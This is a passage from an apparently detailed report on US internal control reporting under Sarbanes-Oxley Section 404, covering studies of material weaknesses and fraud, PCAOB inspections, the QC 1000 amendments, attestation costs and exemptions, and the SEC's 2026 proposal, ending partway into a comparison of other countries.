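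Donelson and colleagues studied fraud by comparing 1,406 yearly observations of companies with material weaknesses to an equal number from similar companies without them. Fraud came to light within three years in 2.49 percent of the observations with material weaknesses and 0.92 percent of the others. They counted a case only if it became public at least a week after the auditor's report, and half of the cases took more than 464 days. Material weakness reports therefore gave advance warning of fraud, although no fraud came to light within three years in more than 97 percent of the observations with material weaknesses.

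Two tests together make it unlikely that the whole difference arises because weakness reports attract investigators, who then find frauds that would have stayed hidden elsewhere. Donelson and colleagues read the first complaint or enforcement release in each of the 36 flagged cases and found that only three mentioned the weakness. Flagged companies also scored more than twice as high on a measure of suspicious accounting patterns, such as unusual accruals, which does not depend on anyone discovering a fraud. Neither test is conclusive, since a lawyer could get the idea for a case from a weakness report and never cite it.

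### Why the Center for Audit Quality found no prediction

*Financial Restatement Trends in the United States* (Center for Audit Quality, 2024) seems to contradict these results. It covers 5,793 restatements from 2013 to 2022 and concludes that the material weaknesses management discloses "are not predictive of restatements." The center's members sell control audits, so it had no obvious interest in reaching this conclusion.

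The center's own summary, *What ten years of restatement trends tell us* (2024), resolves much of the conflict. It reports that companies with control weaknesses were more likely to restate than companies with effective controls, but that the particular accounting issue cited in the control report usually did not predict a restatement. Cunningham, citing the center's data, reports that only 8 to 26 percent of control reports before a material restatement cited the relevant issue, compared with 50 to 60 percent afterward.

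Suppose the pump company reports a material weakness in its warranty estimates and a year later restates its revenue from service contracts. The report counts as a successful warning in a test of whether companies with weaknesses restate more often, but not in a test of whether reports identify the account that was wrong.

The fraud study found the same pattern. Of 27 frauds already under way when the auditor reported a weakness, only five were in an area the auditor had flagged. Entity-level weaknesses, such as untrained accountants or unreliable senior managers, predicted fraud, while weaknesses confined to one account or process did not. This makes sense if having poor accountants can lead a company to misstate any account. Flagging an account may even deter fraud there, because the auditor is likely to test its figures more heavily.

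Timing explains more of the disagreement. Mayer Brown's *CAQ Report on Financial Statement Restatement Trends* notes that reports of ineffective ICFR generally came after the company had announced the restatement. The choice of reports probably matters too, because the center looked at management's assessments, which include those of small exempt companies, many of which report the same weakness every year. In the invented example, suppose 20 percent instead of 5 percent of the companies with correct accounts reported weaknesses. The share of flagged accounts that proved wrong would fall from 17 percent to 5 percent, compared with 2.5 percent of unflagged accounts, even though companies with misstated accounts reported weaknesses just as often.

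Cunningham concludes that control reports explain misstatements after the fact more than they warn of them, and that regulators should put more weight on the accuracy of the figures. The evidence supports him if the aim is to learn which figure is wrong, but it doesn't rule out that a report helps an investor decide how far to trust a company as a whole.

Investors still have reason for caution when a material weakness disappears from the next report. In 18 of the 35 flagged fraud observations in the matched comparison, the company received a clean control opinion before the fraud was revealed. Donelson and colleagues suggest that some managers may have done enough to satisfy the auditor without fully fixing the control.

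### Why companies and auditors did not report weaknesses

Some material weaknesses go unreported because small samples or collusion keep management and the auditor from finding them. Others are fixed before year-end. A company that repaired a control in October may have no weakness to report in December but later have to restate its spring quarter. In other cases, management or the auditor finds the problem but classifies it as less severe than a material weakness, as the officers and the audit partner did at Magnum Hunter.

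Rice and Weber looked for factors that made companies more or less likely to report existing weaknesses. Companies were less likely to report them if they needed outside capital, were larger, or paid their auditor higher fees for non-audit work. A company about to sell new shares has a reason to avoid bad news, and an auditor with other lucrative work from the client has a reason not to press for disclosure. Companies were more likely to report a weakness if they were in poor financial health, had a history of reporting or control problems, or had recently changed their auditor or managers. A new finance chief can blame a weakness on a predecessor, and a new auditor has no earlier clean opinion of its own to defend.

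Weaknesses were also more likely to be reported when auditors put in more effort, which suggests that some went unreported because too little effort went into finding them. Clients of the largest audit firms were less likely to report their weaknesses, whereas Ge and McVay had found the opposite in disclosures made before the first control audits. Rice and Weber are particularly cautious about this result, because auditors also influence which companies restate. If a large audit firm finds a weakness and has the figures corrected before publication, the company never enters the sample. The large firms' clients in the sample are therefore disproportionately those whose auditors missed something.

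Penalties could counter the temptation to stay silent, but they seem to work the other way. Rice, Weber and Wu compared what happened after a restatement to companies that had reported their weaknesses in advance and to those that had not. According to the American Accounting Association, the companies that had given a warning were more likely to suffer each of these consequences:

| Consequence | Increase in likelihood for companies that had reported weaknesses |
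|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |
| Class action lawsuit | 5 to 10% |
| Replacement of the chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15 to 26% |
| Change of auditor | 6 to 9% |

The comparison took account of the size of the misstatement, how long it lasted and how the share price reacted. The result was similar when the sample was limited to cases with evidence of intentional misreporting. The evidence on SEC action is weaker than the evidence on the other consequences.

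Rice and colleagues think a disclosed weakness makes it hard for managers to claim later that they did not know about the problem. At the pump company, a finance chief who reported the missing reconciliation in February cannot easily say in November that the error in receivables surprised him. If he had called the controls effective, he could say he believed they were. His February report would also make it easier for an investor's lawyer to build a case.

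Honesty about their weaknesses may not be the only reason these companies fared worse. Their weaknesses may have been more serious in ways the researchers could not measure. A board may also have good reason to dismiss a finance chief who knew of a weakness and let it lead to a misstatement. And the comparison covers only companies that restated, so it leaves out any that reported a weakness and repaired it in time to avoid a restatement and its consequences.

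Even so, a manager who doubts that he can fix a weakness quickly has little incentive to disclose it. Disclosure brings immediate bad publicity, which he avoids by staying silent if no error comes to light. If one does, he is on average no worse off than a manager who disclosed. The study found no sign that companies faced extra penalties for failing to report a weakness. It argues that the SEC could treat a false control report as a misleading statement under existing law, but concedes that strict enforcement is difficult because the reports involve so much judgment. The SEC's case against Magnum Hunter's officers, a year after the study, shows that such enforcement is possible, though the penalties were small.

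The incentives also make it hard to interpret the fall in adverse opinions after the first years of control audits. Fewer adverse opinions could mean better controls, but Rice and Weber found that companies were also reporting a smaller share of their existing weaknesses over the same period. In 2015 Jeanette Franzel, a member of the PCAOB's board, asked academics to explore whether auditors were finding and disclosing all material weaknesses, according to Calvin's 2017 Duke University dissertation. Public filings can show that a warning was missing, but finding out whether the auditor overlooked the weakness or saw it and classified it as less severe requires reading the auditor's working papers.

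## How the PCAOB inspects control audits

PCAOB inspectors can read the auditor's working papers, which investors and most researchers never see. They use these papers to check whether an auditor who called a company's controls effective had enough evidence for that opinion.

### How inspectors choose and review audits

The PCAOB annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Six firms currently get annual inspections, according to George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's general counsel's office (*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). In 2023, the PCAOB inspected 227 firms and reviewed parts of 793 public company audits (*Staff Update on 2023 Inspection Activities*, PCAOB, 2024).

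Inspectors choose most audits for their risk and some at random. According to the Ohio Society of CPAs (2024), they planned for 2025 to favor the financial, real estate and information technology sectors, sectors where they had found many deficiencies before, and companies that were making acquisitions or might not survive. The share of inspected audits with deficiencies therefore probably overstates the share among all audits. It can also change from year to year just because inspectors picked different companies.

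Inspectors review only selected areas of an audit. At the pump company, they might choose revenue and inventory and leave out payroll. Ho and Flook report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that inspectors looked at revenue in 51 of the 64 Deloitte audits they reviewed in 2025. Inspectors read the working papers for the chosen areas, question the audit team, and send the firm their objections in writing. An auditor who did a test but kept no record of it will have trouble defending herself, because an oral explanation alone is not enough under the PCAOB's documentation standard.

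### What a finding means and who learns of it

The PCAOB puts its most serious findings in Part I.A of the inspection report. In its report on Deloitte, it defines them as deficiencies so significant that the firm had not obtained enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion on the financial statements, ICFR, or both (PCAOB, 2026).

A Part I.A finding is a judgment about the auditor's evidence. In its report on KPMG, the PCAOB (2026) cautions that a finding does not necessarily mean the accounts are materially wrong or that the company has an undisclosed material weakness. Even if all the pump company's controls worked, the audit would be deficient if the auditor had only asked employees about them.

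| Part of the report | What it contains | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits in which the evidence did not support an opinion | Yes |
| I.B | Other breaches of PCAOB standards or rules | Yes |
| I.C | Possible breaches of the independence rules | Yes |
| II | Criticisms of the firm's quality control system | Only if the firm does not fix the problem within 12 months |

The public parts of inspection reports do not name the companies whose audits were deficient. An investor in the pump company can learn that its audit firm had deficiencies in three of 64 audits, but not whether the pump company's audit was one of the three. The company's audit committee can ask the firm, because the law lets the firm tell its clients. Audit committee chairs told the PCAOB that they find deficiency trends and comparisons with other firms particularly useful, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary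 Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*.

Before publication, the firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to challenge it, and the board can change the findings in response. If the firm still disagrees with the final report, it can ask the SEC for a review. This process is confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the draft with the published version.

A finding carries no penalty by itself. For serious violations, the PCAOB can open a disciplinary case and fine a firm or an individual, bar the individual from auditing public companies, revoke the firm's registration, or make the firm hire an independent consultant. In 2024 it fined 49 of the 53 firms and individuals it disciplined over audits, and permanently barred about one in ten of the individuals (Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity 2024 Year in Review*). Fines over audits fell by half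 in 2025, to $17.6 million (JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*).

Most deficient audits lead to no sanction. Inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 46 percent of the 793 audits they reviewed in 2023, or about 365. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary cases over audits that year. By law it must keep each case secret until the case concludes, so a firm's clients may hear of it long after the audit.

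### The 2012 report and the 2013 practice alert

In December 2012 the PCAOB published *Observations from 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms Regarding Deficiencies in Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting*. Its inspectors had reviewed 309 integrated audits by eight firms. In 46 of them (15 percent), the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion on ICFR. In another 50, the inspectors found less serious flaws in the control audit. The share of audits without enough evidence for the ICFR opinion rose to 22 percent in the 2011 inspections.

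In 39 of the 46 audits, the firm also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the financial statements. This is unsurprising, because an auditor who relies on a control without good reason has probably also checked too few of the figures directly.

The same six failures kept recurring. Auditors:

- did not identify and test controls that addressed the actual risks;
- tested managers' reviews too lightly;
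- did not test the data and reports that important controls relied on;
- did too little to update their autumn tests to year-end;
- used other people's work without enough checking;
- did not properly evaluate the deficiencies they found.

The PCAOB suggested several causes, including heavy workloads, poor training, weak communication with the firms' IT specialists, and misuse of the top-down approach. Some critics of the 2007 standard had feared such misuse.

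In October 2013 the PCAOB's staff issued *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11*, which cited the same 15 and 22 percent figures and went through the failures one by one. The alert explained what the PCAOB thought the standard already required, without changing the standard.

### Reviews by managers and the data behind them

In a management review control, a manager reviews figures and investigates anything that seems wrong. The pump company's finance chief does this when he calculates each month what customers should owe and follows up if the ledger differs by more than $500,000. Companies and auditors like these controls because a single review can cover a whole account, but the controls are hard to test because they consist mostly of one person's thinking.

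Suppose the auditor collects the twelve monthly reports and finds the finance chief's signature on each. According to the practice alert, a signature by itself is little or no evidence that the review works. The auditor also has to find out how he arrives at the expected balance, whether $500,000 is a low enough limit, and whether he looks at enough detail. A review of the total could miss a $3 million overstatement in Portugal if a factory's receivables were $3 million too low.

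She then needs to see what he did about the differences. If the gap was $700,000 in April, she should find questions to the accountants, their answers, and perhaps a correction. If the gap never exceeded the limit, she has less evidence to examine. She might repeat his calculation for a few of the months to see whether it would have revealed an error.

Even a careful review fails if the data are wrong. The finance chief's calculation starts from a shipping report that the company's software produces. If a programmer built that report from the billing system instead of the warehouse records, a false invoice would appear in both the ledger and the calculation, and comparing the two would show no difference. The auditor therefore has to test the report, or the controls over the software and the records it uses.

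Ho and Flook report that untested data or reports were still among the most common deficiencies at BDO and Grant Thornton in the 2025 inspections, although the auditors used these data to check the figures directly.

### Whether inspections changed the audits

DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that audit firms issued more adverse ICFR opinions after inspectors reported more deficiencies in the firms' control audits. They compared inspection results across firms and years, controlling for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in the same year.

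DeFond and Lennox also found more adverse opinions among clients whose accounts were misstated at the time, the companies that most deserve a warning. This is good evidence that inspections made control audits more accurate, rather than just scaring auditors into failing sound companies. Firms also raised their fees after more critical inspections, which suggests they did extra work. The study does not show whether the better warnings were worth the money.

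Many people who pay for audits think inspectors demand too much. An audit committee member told GAO that the company's auditor spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while the audit fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's evolving requirements, because the company had not grown nearly as much. Representatives of auditors and finance executives said inspectors were finding more low-level issues and demanding more documentation.

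PCAOB officials replied that the standard has not changed since 2007, that it requires less work than its predecessor, and that their approach to inspections has been consistent. This answers only part of the complaint, because a standard that requires "sufficient" evidence can become more demanding without a change in wording if auditors learn from each inspection what the inspectors will accept. The practice alert's treatment of signatures is an example.

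But 2012 is a misleading starting point. Inspectors had just found that more than one in five control audits lacked sufficient evidence, so some of the extra hours probably went to work that the standard already required. The example also covers only one company. GAO's sample of 98 companies showed no significant change in audit fees from 2019 to 2023, though it does not cover the years when firms were responding to the 2012 report.

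### The client pays the auditor

Inspections matter partly because companies pay their own auditors. If the auditor gives the pump company an adverse opinion, the company may hire another firm. This risk may weigh more on the partner in charge than on the firm, because losing one large client can damage a partner's career.

Congress put the audit committee in charge of the auditor, banned audit firms from selling their clients services such as bookkeeping, and required lead partners to rotate. The committee must also approve in advance any other service the firm sells to the company, such as tax advice. PCAOB rules forbid fees that depend on a result. SEC rules bar auditors and their immediate families from owning shares in the client, and bar firms from rewarding audit partners for selling other services to the companies they audit. Beyond these specific bans, the SEC asks whether a reasonable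 investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor could be impartial.

None of these rules changes the fact that the company pays its auditor. The lead partner rotates, but the firm can stay for decades and wants to keep the fee whoever leads the audit. Inspections counter this pressure, because an auditor who expects an inspector to read her file has a reason to resist a client who wants a deficiency rated as less severe. This works only as long as the inspectors are independent of the firms.

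### A new board

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the apparent request of the SEC's chairman, according to Canadian Accountant.

In January 2026 the SEC named four new members to the PCAOB's board and kept one, George Botic (Newsfile, *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB*, 2026). The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had worked at Ernst & Young for forty years until 2019. The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4 percent, to $362.1 million (Newsfile, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee*, 2026).

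In August 2026 the new board published the 2025 inspection results for the six largest firms. The table shows Ho and Flook's figures for the share of inspected audits with Part I.A deficiencies.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
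| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These rates also include audits in which only the work on the financial statements was deficient, so they are not directly comparable with the 2010 rate of 15 percent.

Kramer doubts that the Big Four improved this much. He calculates a 1 in 14,000 chance that random variation would produce their apparent improvement from 2024 to 2025. He suspects that the board or, less probably, the SEC removed findings that the staff had proposed. The four reports are dated from 21 May to 22 July, with EY's last, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. A law firm had also told auditors that "there has never been a better time" to challenge findings. Kramer admits that he is speculating about a confidential process.

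By his calculation, the drop is unlikely to be luck, but he treats the audits as random samples. If the inspectors chose less risky companies in 2025, the rate could have fallen even if audits were no better and the board was no more lenient. There is also some evidence that audits did improve. Preliminary findings already suggested improvement in 2025, before the new members took office, and the Big Four's rate had been as low as 12 percent in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement*. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The PCAOB published a staff study explaining the smaller improvement of 2024, and a similar study for 2025 would help explain why the rate fell.

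### The quality control standard

The PCAOB's new quality control standard, QC 1000, is due to take effect on 15 December 2026, replacing rules that the accounting profession wrote almost 30 years ago. Audit firms will face requirements roughly like those Section 404(a) sets for companies' accounts. Each firm must identify the risks to the quality of its audits, set up a system to address them, evaluate the system every year, and report the result to the PCAOB with a certification by senior staff, according to Mondo Visione's *SEC Approves A New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*.

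The SEC approved the standard, QC 1000, in September 2024, and the PCAOB later postponed it by a year. On 9 September 2026, the PCAOB (2026) adopted amendments that make it less demanding. For example, a firm may now choose its own evaluation date and consider compensating measures when deciding whether it has a deficiency. The SEC approved the amendments on 2 November, according to Bramwell's (2026) *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*.

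The most disputed amendment removed the requirement for an external reviewer. Firms with more than 100 public clients would have had to appoint at least one independent person to examine how they had judged their own quality control. Ho's *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* reports that Logothetis argued the firm would choose, pay and be able to dismiss the reviewer, giving that person a reason to protect the relationship. The same objection applies to every audit that a client pays for. For audits, Congress addressed it by adding independent audit committees and outside inspectors. Logothetis accepted that a reviewer would need similar safeguards but thought they would be hard to create at private firms.

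In a July comment letter, Jeffrey Mahoney of the PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group had argued that a quality control system needs some independent challenge, and that the board had overstated the reviewer's cost by comparing the job to a directorship at a large company. Botic voted for the amendments, though he would have considered keeping the reviewer at the five firms with more than 500 public clients.

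Without a reviewer, more is left to the inspectors. The board wants them to concentrate on firms' quality control systems instead of deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today. This could reveal causes of deficiencies, such as overworked teams, that inspectors can't see in a single audit file. But a firm's system can look sound in its documentation while its auditors accept signatures as proof of a review, so inspectors will still have to read audit files to know whether the system works. The board scheduled a vote on its strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 and its 2027 budget for 19 November 2026 (PCAOB's *All About Updates* (2026)).

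## Costs and exemptions

A public company pays for its own assessment of internal control and, unless it is exempt, for the auditor's attestation. Control audits became cheaper after the PCAOB replaced its first standard in 2007, but companies kept complaining about the cost. Congress and the SEC have since responded mainly by exempting more companies from attestation.

### What companies spend

Besides the auditor's fee, a company's costs include the staff who document and test controls, the consultants who help them, software, and travel to factories and offices. GAO gives average amounts from a survey that Alexander and colleagues published in 2013, in which 1,454 respondents reported costs for roughly fiscal years 2007 and 2008.

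| Type of cost | Average | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's fee for Section 404 | $676,000 | 48% |
| Company's own staff | $434,000 | 31% |
| Outside consultants | $208,000 | 15% |
| Other | $83,000 | 6% |
| Total | $1,401,000 | 100% |

Many companies did not answer, so the averages may not hold for public companies in general.

The survey does not list technology costs separately, and the share due to Section 404 is hard to measure. If the pump company buys a new order system, the system performs the shipping match but also schedules deliveries and tracks stock. The company would have needed most of the system without Section 404. Staff costs are also hard to separate, because an accountant who reconciles the bank account is doing ordinary bookkeeping as well as operating a control.

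A newer survey, from Protiviti in 2023, covers only internal costs. Companies with a single location spent about $700,000 on average, and those with ten or more spent about $1.6 million. Protiviti told GAO that internal costs had stayed roughly flat since 2016 because companies had moved work to outside firms and cheaper countries. Many companies have also bought AI and cloud software to automate their controls. Automation may save money later, but it raises costs at first because auditors have to test each new system.

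### Estimating the fee for attestation

Companies publish their total audit fee, but it does not show how much they paid for attestation, because many of the auditor's tests serve both the internal control audit and the financial statement audit. Suppose the auditor spends ten hours on the pump company's shipping match and would have spent four if she were auditing only the financial statements. Attestation added six hours, but the four hours are a guess because nobody carries out the smaller audit. The $676,000 in the survey therefore depends on how someone at each company or its audit firm divided the fee.

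GAO identified 539 companies that lost their exemption and first needed attestation in 2020, 2021 or 2022, picked 102 at random, and obtained the audit fees of 98. The median increase in audit fees in the year they lost the exemption was $219,000, or 13 percent.

Some of that increase was probably unrelated to attestation. Companies usually lose their exemption because they have grown, and bigger companies cost more to audit. Fees in the sample also rose by almost 6 percent a year from 2019 to 2023, mostly because of a 21 percent jump in 2021. But the figure leaves out some of the cost of attestation, because some companies had paid their auditors to start testing controls early. The median increase was $80,000 in the year before the change and $47,000 in the year after.

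To allow for growth, GAO ran a regression on the 96 companies in the sample that had revenue. It estimated that audit fees were 19 percent higher in years with attestation than in years without, after accounting for each company's revenue and for changes that affected all the companies in the same year.

Every company in the sample changed status, so GAO's comparison of nonexempt and exempt companies is between the same companies at different times. The result is weak evidence about companies that have always needed attestation or have never come near a threshold, and GAO warns that its sample does not represent public companies as a whole. The regression also uses total audit fees, so if a company bought a competitor in the year it lost its exemption, the fees for the extra audit work may be counted as a cost of attestation.

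In 2019, the SEC estimated the total cost of attestation at $210,000 per company per year. It also cited a 2017 study that found audit fees rose by 8.8 percent, or about $100,000. According to the study, the full cost could be much higher once staff time and outside vendors are included.

Attestation was more expensive in the first years. GAO cites Kinney and Shepardson (2011), who estimated that between 2004 and 2007, audit fees rose by more than 50 percent in the year a company became subject to attestation. Fees at companies already subject to it rose by about 8 percent over the same period.

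The early rules also let researchers compare similar companies that did and did not have to comply with Section 404. Companies with a public float (the market value of the shares held by outside investors) just above $75 million had to comply, while those just below did not have to yet. Iliev compared companies on either side of this line in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), one of the studies that GAO reviewed. According to the SEC, some research has found significantly higher audit costs and lower stock returns at small companies that needed attestation than at exempt companies of similar size.

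Lower returns suggest that investors expected compliance to cost these companies more than it benefited them. This evidence is hard to apply today because the early audits followed the more demanding 2004 standard. The SEC had also postponed all of Section 404 for companies below the threshold, so a comparison from those years includes the cost of management's assessment as well as the auditor's attestation.

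### Why a fixed cost weighs more on small companies

Much of the work in a control audit does not grow with the company. A sample of 25 approvals gives the auditor about the same confidence whether the credit department approved 2,000 orders or 20,000. A small company, like a large one, has a bank account to reconcile, a year-end process to document and an audit committee to evaluate.

Suppose attestation costs every company $150,000 plus 0.01 percent of revenue, and every company earns a pre-tax profit of 8 percent of revenue, as the pump company does.

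| Revenue | Cost of attestation | Share of revenue | Share of pre-tax profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $152,000 | 0.76% | 9.5% |
| $100 million | $160,000 | 0.16% | 2.0% |
| $500 million | $200,000 | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| $5 billion | $650,000 | 0.013% | 0.2% |

The largest company pays more than four times as much as the smallest, but the cost is a far smaller share of its profit. GAO found the same pattern in actual costs. In Protiviti's survey, companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent $1 million to $1.3 million on internal compliance, and companies with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. A company in the second group has more than 10 times the revenue of a $1 billion company, but typically spends less than twice as much.

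A small company may need more testing than its size suggests. If it has only three accountants, the auditor may find more exceptions to follow up, whereas a large company can afford automated controls that the auditor can check quickly.

The burden is heaviest for a company with no revenue, because it has to pay the auditor with money that investors gave it for other purposes. A biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would raise its audit fee from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. Such companies have an incentive to give high estimates because they want to keep their exemption. But even GAO's median of $219,000 would matter to a biotechnology company deciding whether to hire another scientist.

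### Staying below the threshold

If attestation costs a company more than it is worth, the company has a reason to stay small enough to avoid it, for instance by buying back shares. The current rules make this easier because they measure public float on a single day, the last business day of the company's second fiscal quarter. A company with a float of $76 million in June could buy back $2 million of its shares before that day and remain exempt.

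A company whose float is nearing $75 million also has good reason to act before it reaches that threshold, because afterward it generally stays subject to the stricter rules until its float falls below $60 million, unless it qualifies for a separate exemption for low revenue. Regulators set the exit threshold lower so that companies would not change status every time their share price moved.

Researchers can look for such behavior by comparing the number of companies just below the threshold with the number just above it. If no companies were avoiding the threshold, about as many should have floats of $70 million to $75 million as floats of $75 million to $80 million. An unusually large number just below the line, which economists call bunching, suggests that some companies are keeping their floats down. Researchers can also use the size of the cluster to estimate how costly companies think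 the rules are, as Ewens, Xiao and Xu did in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2024), another study on GAO's list. The SEC acknowledges that some studies have found bunching below thresholds that trigger more disclosure.

Bunching does not show how much of this avoidance is due to attestation, because the $75 million threshold has also determined how soon a company must file its reports. A company might stay below it to gain two more weeks to file its annual report.

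In a 2014 study cited by GAO, Bova and colleagues found that the cost of going public and complying with Sarbanes-Oxley led some smaller private companies to sell themselves to a public company instead.

### How the exemptions grew

Section 404 had no size threshold when Congress passed it, but the smallest companies never had to obtain attestation. From 2003 to 2009 the SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies with a float below $75 million. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act made their exemption permanent.

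Dodd-Frank also required the SEC to study how it could reduce the burden on companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million. The SEC's staff reported in April 2011 that costs had fallen after the 2007 reforms and recommended keeping the attestation requirement for these companies.

The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 also exempted emerging growth companies from attestation for up to five years after they go public. A company loses this status early if its annual revenue reaches $1.235 billion, if it issues more than $1 billion of ordinary debt within three years, or if it becomes a large accelerated filer.

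The exemption may raise the cost of going public. GAO cites Chaplinsky and colleagues (2017), who found that emerging growth companies sold their shares at a larger discount when they went public than similar companies had before the JOBS Act. Investors may have wanted a lower price because they knew less about the companies. But the Act also relaxed other disclosure rules, so the discount does not measure how much investors value attestation.

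In 2020 the SEC added the revenue test, which exempts companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue and a float below $700 million. The SEC intended it largely for companies such as biotechnology firms, which can have a high market value for years before they sell anything.

The table shows the rules for a company entering each category today. An emerging growth company is exempt even if it falls in the third row.

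| Public float | Annual revenue | Attestation required? |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $75 million | Any | No |
| $75 million to less than $700 million | Less than $100 million | No |
| $75 million to less than $700 million | $100 million or more | Yes |
| $700 million or more | Any | Yes |

To fall into either of the last two rows, a company must also have reported to the SEC for at least 12 months and filed one annual report. So even a very large new company can leave attestation out of its first annual report.

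### The SEC's proposal of May 2026

On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed to replace most of these rules with one threshold. Only large accelerated filers would need attestation, and a company would become one only after its float had been at least $2 billion for two years in a row. The SEC would measure the float using the average share price over the last ten trading days of the second quarter, so a brief jump in the price would have less effect.

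A company with a float of $1.9 billion in June 2027, $2.3 billion in June 2028 and $2.5 billion in June 2029 would first need attestation for its 2029 accounts. If its float then fell below $2 billion, it would still need attestation for at least one more year.

Every new public company would also be exempt for its first five years, whatever its size. A company that went public with a $50 billion float could wait until it had been reporting for 60 months to get attestation, which the current rules would require from its second annual report. The SEC asked in its proposal whether the largest new public companies should have to start sooner.

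Under the proposal, roughly 81 percent of companies would not need attestation, but most of them are already exempt. Of the 1,596 companies that would become exempt, 964 are currently large accelerated filers. Non-accelerated filers' share of total public float would rise from 1.2 percent to 6.5 percent.

The SEC estimates that its amendments would save companies $1.9 billion a year, but this figure includes savings from shorter disclosures and other changes. If attestation costs $210,000 per company, the 1,596 new exemptions would save about $335 million a year. The actual savings from these exemptions may be higher, because the newly exempt companies are larger than those used to estimate the cost.

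The SEC chose $2 billion because it would roughly restore the coverage that the large accelerated filer category had when the agency created it in 2005. The threshold was then $700 million, which covered about 18 percent of companies and nearly 95 percent of public float. Because share prices have risen, the same threshold now covers 35 percent of companies and almost 99 percent of float. A $2 billion threshold would cover about 19 percent of companies and 93.5 percent of float.

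This argument is reasonable for filing deadlines, which were the reason for the 2005 category, but much weaker for attestation, which in 2005 applied from $75 million. The SEC calculates that the $700 million threshold would now be $3.85 billion if it had risen with the S&P 500. The same increase would raise a $75 million threshold to only about $410 million.

### Arguments over the proposal

The SEC argues that lower costs would encourage more companies to go public and stay public. The number of companies filing on its domestic forms fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. Investors usually get much less information from private companies than from public ones, so having more public companies could benefit investors overall, even if they had weaker assurance about the controls at each newly exempt company.

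It is uncertain how many companies stay out of public markets because of the attestation requirement. The SEC cites some studies that blame regulation for the decline in the number of public companies and others that attribute it to mergers and the growth of private capital. GAO cites a 2023 study by Cheng, who found that JOBS Act provisions were associated with a roughly 33 percent higher likelihood of completing an offering after filing publicly. But the JOBS Act changed several rules at once, and GAO considers its effect on the number of offerings unclear.

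Most companies that go public are emerging growth companies, which are already exempt from attestation for up to five years. The SEC concedes that the proposal might do little to attract companies that plan only a few years ahead. It could have more influence on very large private companies, which do not qualify for that status, and on public companies that are considering leaving the public market.

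Comments were due by 20 July. Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal* reports that the comments focused on the $2 billion threshold, the wider exemption from attestation, the five-year wait and the reduced disclosures. Companies have broadly welcomed the SEC's deregulation, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026). Supporters can cite the cost estimates and the study that found no clear harm from the 2020 exemption, while opponents warn that exempt companies are slower to fix control weaknesses.

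George Georgiev, a law professor with no audit fees at stake, supports simpler categories in his comment letter but opposes adopting the proposal in its current form (Georgiev, 2026). He objects that Congress designed the emerging growth exemption as a temporary way for companies to adjust to being public, whereas the SEC would make lighter rules the permanent default for any company that stays below the new threshold.

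The small share of public float measures how much of investors' money is in exempt companies, not how likely those companies are to publish wrong accounts, so it does not settle this disagreement. In 2020, the SEC considered exempting all "smaller reporting companies", a category that included companies with floats up to $250 million. It decided against this partly because their financial statements might become less reliable. The new proposal would exempt companies with floats up to eight times that size.

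Georgiev also questions whether the SEC has the legal authority to exempt so many companies. In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress amended Sarbanes-Oxley to add Section 404(c), which exempts any company that is neither an "accelerated filer" nor a "large accelerated filer". The SEC defines both terms. By abolishing the first category and narrowing the second, it would extend the exemption to most of the companies that now need attestation.

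The wording of Section 404(c) gives the SEC a plausible case for widening the exemption by changing a definition, as it did in 2020. But when Congress wrote the section, accelerated filers were companies with floats of at least $75 million, and Congress asked only for a study for those just above that line. Georgiev raises the major questions doctrine, under which US courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political significance. A court would have to decide whether the power to define terms includes the power to exempt four-fifths of public companies from a central part of the law.

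The proposal had not become a final rule by December 2026, so the existing exemptions still applied. Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework* expected that the SEC could adopt it as early as the first half of 2027. A&O Shearman warns that the SEC's reforms may not survive a change of administration. This gives a newly exempt company a reason to keep its controls auditable, because attestation has start-up costs that the company would have to pay again if a later SEC restored the requirement.

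## Internal control reporting in other countries

The SEC's proposal would require only management's assessment of controls from most US public companies. Canada has relied on management's assessment alone since 2008, and British boards will publish their first declarations on controls in 2027, also without an auditor's opinion. China and South Korea, by contrast, have extended control audits to smaller companies. Each country has had to decide who assesses the controls, which criteria apply, whether an auditor gives an opinion, and what happens if the controls are ineffective.

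| Country | Who assesses | Criteria | Auditor's opinion | If controls are ineffective |
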